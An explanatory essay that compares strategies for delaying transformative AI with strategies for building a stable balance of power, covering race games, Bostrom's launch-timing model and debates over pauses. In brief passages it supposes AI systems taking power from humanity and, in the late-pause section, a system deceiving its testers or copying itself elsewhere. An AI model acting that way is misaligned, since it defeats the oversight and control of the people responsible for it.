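# Delay or a Stable New Equilibrium: Two Strategies for Managing Transformative AI

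## What are the two strategies, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy, war and government is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Many people who expect it within years or decades think its arrival could go very badly, and they disagree about what governments and companies should do beforehand. Some plans are meant mainly to delay powerful AI, while others are meant to create an arrangement of power and institutions that can last once it exists. The two aims are compatible, and some people hold both, but a plan can fully achieve one and fail at the other.

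Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, though AI could transform the economy well before reaching that level. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. It could shrink the time available to prepare from decades to a year or two.

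In 2026 outsiders tried to measure whether AI had begun to speed up AI research and development. METR, an independent research organisation, published one such attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. Benchmark scores for those models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. The figure is uncertain, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted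 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of the most capable) to help improve its successors. The same day OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A day later Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that AI research should pause as soon as possible. A leading developer and its critics now agree that people can choose the pace,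 but they disagree widely about how much slower it should be and how to use the extra time.

### Four dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four outcomes that any strategy has to prevent.

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and take power away from humanity, perhaps killing everyone.
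- Misuse: malicious or careless people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by building a biological weapon.
- War: conflict over AI between great powers causes catastrophic harm. A state may fear that its rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position, and may attack while it still can.
- Lock-in of bad rule: a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change, as under a stable global dictatorship.

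Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Many people who work on AI think this is much less likely, but one can accept the list without accepting Barnett and Scher's odds.

Delay helps with some of these dangers more than others, and so does a good balance of power among states. Alignment research takes time, so delay clearly matters for loss of control. Delay alone does less about lock-in, because a ruler who obtains an all-powerful AI system in 2040 is no less dangerous than one who obtains it in 2030. A good balance of power, meanwhile, does not make AI systems do what their builders want. Barnett and Scher's ratings fit this picture. They judge that an internationally coordinated halt would leave a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, but they give it only a middling rating on lock-in and list among its drawbacks that it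 is "not a complete strategy". This concession carries more weight because both of them advocate a halt.

### When AI arrives, and into what

A delay strategy is a plan whose main aim is to make powerful AI arrive later, by slowing, pausing or halting its development. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the basic argument. Safety work takes time. If at some stage there is too little of it to make the next generation of systems safe, and developers go ahead anyway, humanity may not survive. Someone who admits that such a situation is realistic, and who still rejects all restraint, has no plan for it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.)

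An equilibrium strategy mainly aims to change who controls powerful AI when it arrives, who can check those in control, and what happens to a state or company that tries to seize everything. Its advocates can accept everything Carlsmith says about time, but they worry about what happens when the delay ends. If the same rivals then face each other with the same fears and better chips, the extra years will only have postponed the crisis.

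Many proposals combine the two aims. For example, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries in the meantime, according to Axios' *First look*.

### Degrees of delay

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, AI researchers, forecasters and campaigners debated the idea of a pause online in 2023 but could not agree on what the word covered. There are at least four degrees of pause.

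A slowdown lowers the speed of development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for one, and adds that progress "will still seem fast". The length of the delay depends on the slowdown's details. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days before each new model is allowed to help with research, throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks while research continues would cause an estimated delay of two or three days. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the model would have to be wrong by a large factor for either measure to cause a year's delay.

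The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares such measures to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver should stop. The comparison is fair if there is a point past which mistakes are fatal and nobody can see that point coming. If the danger rises gradually, with warning signs, slowing down does help.

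A conditional pause begins or ends when some test is met. One version is a system of checkpoints, under which a model that reaches a defined level of capability may go no further until its developer shows evidence of specific safety properties. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes this as another of Amodei's suggestions. A second version, the "surgical pause" of the 2023 debate, would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last slightly less time than the leader's head start over its rivals. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the right length for a two-year lead is 1.9999 years. But nobody knows exactly how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

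A halt is an enforced stop to frontier development, and it may have a fixed term. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking for a stop of six months. In October 2026, a group of over two dozen academics proposed one closer to ten years. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the group, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the scheme in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A known weakness of a fixed term is overhang, in which unused compute, or known but unused methods, build up during the stop and allow a sudden jump in capability when restraint ends.

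Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Barnett and Scher's proposal falls between an indefinite ban and a conditional pause. Their moratorium might last decades, and it would lift once researchers had good grounds for confidence that development could resume safely. For now, they ask only for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, to be ready before anyone decides to use it.

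### What makes an arrangement an equilibrium

In game theory, a situation is in equilibrium when no party can do better by changing its own conduct while the others keep theirs the same. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence or go slow. Suppose that if your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order lies somewhere between the two countries' preferred outcomes.

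Carlsmith leaves open how much each surviving world is worth. Say that extinction counts as 0, an order led by your own country as 1, one led by the rival as 0.4, and the compromise as 0.7. Say also that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected value to your country is then:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

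A country does better by matching its rival's pace. Going slow is better if the rival goes slow (0.63 against 0.50), and rushing is better if the rival rushes (0.33 against 0.16). If the rival reasons the same way, believing its own project is the safer one, there are two equilibria, one where both go slow and one where both rush. Both countries prefer the first, but either can persist because neither country gains by changing its pace on its own.

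The example also shows how an equilibrium can break. Suppose a new government in one country puts the extinction risk of its own project at 20% instead of 50%. Rushing alone is now worth 0.80 to it, more than the 0.63 from mutual restraint, so it rushes. A *stable* equilibrium is therefore one that no party able to overturn it has reason to overturn, and that also recovers from ordinary shocks, such as a change of government, a false alarm or a technical surprise.

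A peaceful arrangement can be unstable. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it was not at war with the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had strong reasons to end that monopoly, and it did. A stable arrangement can also be bad. In the table, the mutual rush is a bad equilibrium, and a world dictatorship with no rivals and perfect surveillance might be the most stable arrangement of all. Such a dictatorship would be a unipolar world, in which one actor or coalition holds overriding force. In a multipolar world, several actors or coalitions hold comparable force. Either kind of world could be stable or unstable, and decent or horrible.

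### Each strategy needs some of the other

An agreed delay has to be an equilibrium for as long as it lasts, or somebody who can break it will. The essay *Why I think pause is impossible* argues that this condition cannot hold. Rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate because each expects to lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating once. This works only if the others can respond later. The first to reach superintelligence might gain such complete control that the others never could, and the threat of losing future cooperation would then deter nobody. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar view in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, he wrote that in a tight race, any arms control equilibrium in the early phase around superintelligence "seems extremely unstable" because breaking out is too easy.

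Both arguments assume that a party that cheats and wins will benefit. On Carlsmith's numbers, winning has an even chance of killing the winner, so a government that believes those numbers has much less reason to cheat. A government that thinks alignment is easy has as much reason to cheat as Aschenbrenner supposes. Whether a delay holds therefore depends partly on what the parties believe about the risk, and partly on verification, which is how each checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

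A stable equilibrium also depends on delay. Lasting arrangements need institutions, inspectors and some trust, and these take time that fast progress in AI may not leave. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which great powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It stays stable only if each side can detect and disrupt a dangerous project before the project delivers a decisive advantage. They suspect that guaranteeing this might require so much coordination that the result would resemble the Off Switch. Lifland concludes that a pause should come first, with the time used to negotiate an international deal. Amodei resists pausing first because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

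### A theory of victory

The research group Convergence Analysis offers a way to compare such different plans. It argues that AI governance usually works from a list of disasters to avoid, and that a measure against one can undermine the defence against another. It proposes that each actor instead state a "theory of victory", a military term for a desired end state and a route to it. The end state should provide existential security, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low and stays low, and should leave humanity free to change course later. The route must be plausible and specify what people should do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier.

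Convergence Analysis uses "very low" to mean an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. An arrangement with a 1% chance of collapse each year would fall short, because it would last a century on average and have about a 63% chance of collapsing within its first hundred years. At 0.1% a year, the chance of collapse within a hundred years is just under 10%. Convergence Analysis thinks nuclear deterrence also falls short, even though no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because it works only as long as the nuclear powers behave rationally.

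By this standard, a six-month pause is incomplete because it has a route but no end state. A description of a well-balanced world is also incomplete if it doesn't explain how to get there. Convergence Analysis accepts an indefinite ban as an end state that is secure while it holds and can be reversed, but doubts whether anyone could establish and keep one. A ban that did hold indefinitely would be a stable equilibrium, so in that extreme case the two strategies are the same.

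The standard may be too high. Few political institutions have lasted several hundred years, and nobody could show in advance that a new one would. Convergence Analysis also gives a milder version, which requires the risk to stay negligible only long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. A long delay might meet this milder standard if people used it to plan.

The choice between the strategies therefore depends on several questions, some of which evidence can help answer. How much would a year of delay improve safety, and what would be lost by waiting? Would the United States and China each be better off going slow, and do their governments believe they would? Could inspectors detect cheating in time, and for how many years could they keep doing so as chips improve and training needs fewer of them? What arrangement between states would survive a sudden advance by one of them, and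 what would stop a government or a company from using AI to seize power at home? If there is only enough political will for one large effort, should it go first into delaying AI or into deciding who will hold power when the delay ends?

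## What does a delay buy, and what does it cost?

A delay gives people time, and its value depends on how they use it. The most obvious use is alignment research. Evaluators could also learn to measure how dangerous a system is before anyone relies on it, and governments could build defences against threats that existing AI makes easier to create, such as new pathogens. Voters and legislatures could debate what they want from the technology. States could set up the inspectorates and negotiate the treaties that a stable equilibrium would need.

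None of this happens just because years pass. Suppose a government bans all work on advanced models, including the experiments that safety researchers need. If those researchers can learn little without such models, the next training run will be nearly as dangerous after a ten-year ban as before it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the main purpose of restraint should be research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. The authorities would have to stop dangerous development, let safety research continue, and approve new systems that meet the standard. Some advocates of a halt would leave out the research because they think alignment work on today's kind of AI is hopeless or will accidentally lead to more powerful AI. They would instead use the time to develop ways of making humans more capable, which would probably require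 a much longer delay.

### The price of a year

If superintelligence would end most deaths from disease and ageing, then people will die during a delay whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year out of a population of about 8 billion, or 0.75%. Each percentage point of risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Counting only people now alive, another year of delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith, who uses the same death rate, thinks safety work could easily cut the risk by more than this each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

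If the risk that superintelligence kills everybody starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay brings it down to 18%, which on average saves 160 million lives and loses 60 million. The tenth year cuts the risk by just under 0.8 points, which is barely enough to justify the wait, and an eleventh would cut it by 0.7 points, which is too little. The best delay is therefore ten years, which leaves a 7% risk. A typical person alive today would then have about an 86% chance of living until superintelligence arrives and surviving its arrival, compared with 80% without a delay.

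This is a simplification, and the threshold changes with its assumptions. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, a year of delay would cause half as much loss and the threshold would be about 0.38 points. If the cures add only 20 years of life, the 60 million people who die during a year's delay lose 1.2 billion years in total, while a catastrophe takes 60 years each from 8 billion people (the 40 they could expect anyway, plus the extra 20). The threshold then drops to 0.25 points. If a catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the threshold doubles to 1.5 points. A lag between the arrival of superintelligence and the cures makes little difference, since a year's delay still pushes the cures back by a year.

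The most uncertain number is the rate at which the risk falls. Nobody has measured it, and the tenth a year in the example is only an illustration. By this calculation, a delay is worthwhile if safety research is expected to lower the risk by three percentage points a year, but no delay is worthwhile if the expected reduction is half a point.

### A model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes a fuller version of this problem. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and leaves out more exotic matters such as the moral status of digital minds. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, but a better surgeon may become available if the patient can survive the wait.

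In the simplest version, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

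The next version allows waiting, and it has four variables. The catastrophe risk of an immediate launch is *p*₀, and safety work shrinks it at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the launch comes after *t* years, the expected years of life remaining are:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

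The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow success. Waiting makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to enjoy it. The best launch date is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now. These are some of Bostrom's results for the length of the wait:

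| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

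Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, a shorter wait is enough. In the top row, where safety does not improve at all, the best course is to launch immediately even at an 80% risk of extinction, because waiting would not lower the risk and more people would die in the meantime.

Bostrom then adds refinements, which he finds leave the general pattern intact but can change individual results a lot. For example, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount future years at 3%, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. If people also prefer securing some extra life to gambling on an enormous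 amount, the best wait is 4.4 years. The risk that remains at the best launch date can also be large. With all these refinements, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is still about 21% at that date.

There is a more basic problem with the death rate. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk fell by a tenth each year, the best delay was ten years, but the table gives eight months for the same inputs. The results differ mainly because Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Most people die in old age, so a constant rate that gives the right average lifespan greatly overstates deaths in the early years. With a death rate of 0.75%, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years. People alive today will die at a higher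 rate as they grow older, but even at 1% the best delay is between eight and nine years. The model therefore supports haste much less strongly than its headline results suggest, at least when the risk is substantial.

### Early or late

A year of delay may improve safety more once superintelligence exists than before. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once developers have the real system, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

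In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the annual rate rises to 70% for the first three or four months, falls to 25% for the following year, and then returns to 5%. Safety work in the first 1.3 years with the finished system therefore removes almost half the remaining risk, which would take nearly 13 years at the earlier rate. The best pause after the system exists is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

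If the world could also choose how fast to reach that point, the best plan at either level of risk would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best plan then has no fixed launch date and depends on the test results. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because good results let developers go ahead sooner.

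The argument for pausing late is good, though it relies on assumed rates. The advice to hurry to that point is less robust. If the initial risk is 50%, the windfall lowers it to 26%. Another year of ordinary safety work beforehand would lower it by a further 1.3 percentage points, well above the 0.75% of people who die in a year at the real death rate. Hurrying is better only if the initial risk is lower or if one discounts the future.

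A late pause also depends on the finished system doing no harm while researchers study it. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, and a system that could deceive its testers or copy itself elsewhere would be dangerous well before its developer released it. A late pause would also be hard to arrange. The simplest kind is for the leading developer to use up its lead, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years his scenario calls for. Carlsmith adds that if AI is making biological attacks easier, waiting at a high level of capability is riskier than waiting at a lower one. An early pause carries a political risk, since people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more.

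### When future generations count

Carlsmith considers it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole human future is at risk. If future people count, the deaths of individuals during a delay matter much less than whether humanity survives the delay. The relevant risk of waiting is then the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, permanently ruins civilisation. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

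The threshold for another year of delay therefore falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.1. If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, delay is now worthwhile for 29 years instead of ten, and the risk at launch is just under 1% instead of 7%. This assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers entirely. If it removed only some of them, the case for waiting would be stronger.

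*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) presents an earlier model of this kind, in which waiting is worthwhile until the rate of safety improvement falls to the rate of background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore encourage some of them to launch sooner, so it will not always reduce the total risk.

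Giving future people even partial weight can lengthen the best delay. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.) With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008. In every case, the best launch date moved at least four years later.

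Other readers attacked the person-affecting view itself. One argued that it implies every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a sound view. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on possible people in the distant future. He is probably right about the spending, but that doesn't mean voters are indifferent to extinction. Many of them have children, and extinction would end those children's hopes of a family and a future.

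### Building the brakes

Carlsmith mainly concludes that it is important to be able to restrain AI when the evidence calls for it. Nobody yet knows whether the risk is closer to 5% or 50%, and the best length of delay differs enormously between the two. A civilisation with this ability can act on what it learns about the risk instead of having to accept it however high it turns out to be. He guesses that with ideal coordination, people would use it to delay superintelligence for at least several years.

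He pictures restraint as a decision about whether to go on, made again at each new level of capability, and he warns against thinking of it as a single pause that solves the problem for good. Within a country, he would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that its system met clear safety standards. The company's safety case would need to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He thinks international restraint is much harder, and whether anyone could enforce it is a separate question.

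He also thinks the standards for resuming can be too strict, as when some advocates ask for a formal proof of safety or near-universal scientific agreement. Once the risk is down to 1% and falling by a tenth each year, another year of waiting removes only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as Carlsmith's background risk adds. Waiting longer than that for a proof would add more risk than it removes.

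Carlsmith has serious reservations about restraint in practice. International restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and a badly designed version could give authoritarian governments an advantage. So he wants the ability to slow AI development to be in place, but accepts that it may sometimes be right not to use it, even when a real risk of losing control remains. He also rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign for restraint instead.

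### Problems that remain after alignment

All this treats loss of control as the main danger. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Michael Dickens argues that a pause would be just as useful against the dangers that remain if alignment succeeds. He lists eight, including misuse, coups carried out with AI, permanent mass unemployment, the mistreatment of AI systems that may have feelings, and moral error. He thinks the future could be catastrophically bad if even one goes unsolved.

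This favours a general remedy. Suppose each of the eight problems independently has a 90% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all eight is then 43%. Guaranteeing a solution to one raises that to only 48%, whereas extra time that lifts every chance to 95% raises it to 66%. The numbers are invented, and the eight problems surely overlap, but if the list is right, work on a single problem does seem to help little.

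Dickens sees a dilemma in the plan to build an aligned superintelligence and ask it to solve the remaining problems. If its values are fixed, its makers must get every moral question right beforehand. If it is corrigible, meaning that it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, humanity can keep working on those questions, but whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access instead would let malicious people do enormous harm. He allows that some middle way may exist, but thinks it is far off.

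One reply in the discussion is that these are not really separate problems. A superintelligence aligned with a particular person would deal with unemployment or animal suffering as that person would wish on reflection, so the remaining contest is over whose wishes it serves. Dickens responds that power-hungry people would win that contest, and that he sees no way to prevent this except not to build the system.

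That exchange exposes a gap in Dickens's case. More time clearly helps with questions that need thought, such as whether AI systems can suffer, but it helps much less with a struggle for power unless people use it to build institutions that can restrain the winners. Some pauses would make that struggle worse. Bostrom points out that a ban that exempts national security would push AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater danger of coups. Dickens isn't confident that campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort, and he accepts that a global pause would be hard to achieve. His more modest complaint, that research agendas on these problems usually ignore the option of a pause, is harder to dismiss.

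### Who pays, and for how long

Delay harms some people more than others. A healthy 25-year-old can wait 15 years for better odds, but many 80-year-olds cannot, and people who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. Bostrom concludes that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want superintelligence sooner than his main results suggest. Many old people would also accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, though he notes that the young have parents and grandparents too, which may give them a reason to want superintelligence sooner.

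During a delay, AI systems that are narrower, or less able to act on their own, could still provide some of the benefits by helping with medicine and raising productivity. Carlsmith thinks enthusiasts for such systems underrate how much these limits would give up. Still, if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, waiting would do far less harm. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, after which 50 years of delay might harm existing people less than ten would now. Forgone growth would mean lower incomes, and Bostrom also fears that a pause could bring on a recession in which people come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources.

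A delay would also leave the world exposed to its other dangers for longer, including misuse of the AI it already had. If the death rate doubled once near-superintelligent systems existed, the pauses Bostrom finds optimal would mostly be shorter, but not dramatically so. Delay can also build up an overhang.

A pause that never ended would be far worse than any of this. Each time the date for resuming arrived, those in charge could decide to wait a little longer. In the earlier example, ten years of delay raised a living person's chance of reaching a safe post-superintelligence world from 80% to about 86%. A chance of around 7% that the pause became permanent would wipe out that gain. Someone who cares mostly about future generations should worry less about this, because a ban on superintelligence, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

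These odds depend on the kind of pause. When a leading company slows down alone, its pause ends as soon as a rival catches up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban has no such limit, because development would stop everywhere. The strict enforcement that made the ban effective would also make it easier to extend forever.

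## Is it in anyone's interest to slow down?

Even if a delay would make the world safer, a government might expect to lose by slowing down. People who make this objection usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This describes AI development fairly well if the risk of catastrophe is low. At higher risks, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, as a simple example shows.

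### One game at three levels of risk

Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes, and each scores 0. If one races alone and succeeds, it gains 10 and its rival, now at its mercy, loses 30. In a catastrophe, each country loses 90. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time, so each scores −10 on average. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe when one country races and *q* the chance when both do. The scores are illustrative.

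The expected payoffs to a country are:

- racing while the rival pauses: 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*
- pausing while the rival races: −30(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = −30 − 60*p*
- racing while the rival races: −10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* = −10 − 80*q*

| | *p* = 5%, *q* = 10% | *p* = 20%, *q* = 30% | *p* = 60%, *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You race, rival pauses | 5 | −10 | −50 |
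| You pause, rival races | −33 | −42 | −66 |
| Both race | −18 | −34 | −74 |

When the risks are 5% and 10%, a country does better by racing whether its rival pauses (5 rather than 0) or races (−18 rather than −33). Both countries therefore race and end up with −18 each, although both could have had 0 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would need penalties to survive because each side would gain by cheating.

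At 20% and 30%, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses (0 against −10) and to race if its rival races (−34 against −42). So mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in Carlsmith's example. This is an assurance game: each side is willing to pause if it can be sure the other will too. Writers on AI also call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

If the chance of disaster is 60% when one country goes ahead and 80% when both do, each country does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 0 and going ahead yields −50. If the rival goes ahead, pausing still yields −66 against −74, because joining in would make disaster more likely.

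A country gains by racing alone only when 10 − 100*p* is above zero, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. In general, this threshold is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the loss from a catastrophe, here 10/(10 + 90). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also finds this. The 30 points that a country loses if its rival wins do not appear in the formula, so fear of coming second cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

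The fear does affect how much trust a country needs. With risks of 20% and 30%, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is less than 56% likely to be racing. If defeat counted as a loss of 60 points instead of 30, that limit would fall to 32%. A country also needs much more trust when the danger is only just past the dividing line. With risks of 12% and 20%, it should pause only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival isn't racing.

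Pausing dominates only if a second racer adds enough danger. Suppose that *p* and *q* are both 60%. A country whose rival is racing then gets −58 by racing and −66 by pausing, so it races. It would also race at any other risk below 100%, as long as *p* and *q* were equal. They would be equal if only the first superintelligence could cause a disaster. If each project instead had its own independent chance of causing one, pausing would dominate once *p* passed 25%.

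### When would a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), analyses a fuller version of this problem. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses accepts no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which may be greater than 1.

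The chance of winning depends on each state's capability and on a variable σ, which sets how sharply a small edge in capability or speed decides the contest. For two evenly matched states, a state should pause if its rival also pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (2 × 0.15) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1) / (2 × 0.15) − 1.

Here *B* is 0.15/σ and measures the advantage that a state gets from cutting corners. The formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

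| Evenly matched states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause on its own. Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or σ is larger. The parameter σ works more like the amount of luck in who finishes first, and a state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always wins in their model.

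If one state is well ahead, it can choose to pause while the laggard races, even though both understand the danger. This happens, for example, when the prize is winner-takes-all, σ is 0.1, the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speed, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard races because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

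The model supports a moratorium less strongly than the paper's title suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence safely. In the illustrative game, winning is 40 points better than losing and a catastrophe is 60 points worse than losing, which makes *C* 1.5. That is just below the top row's lower threshold of 1.6, so in Roussel and colleagues' model two evenly matched states would race at a 15% risk, whereas the illustrative game is an assurance game at that risk. The results differ because a mutual pause in their model leaves each state with an even chance of losing. Their "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt. A real halt that kept both sides safe from defeat would be easier to justify, at least while it lasted.

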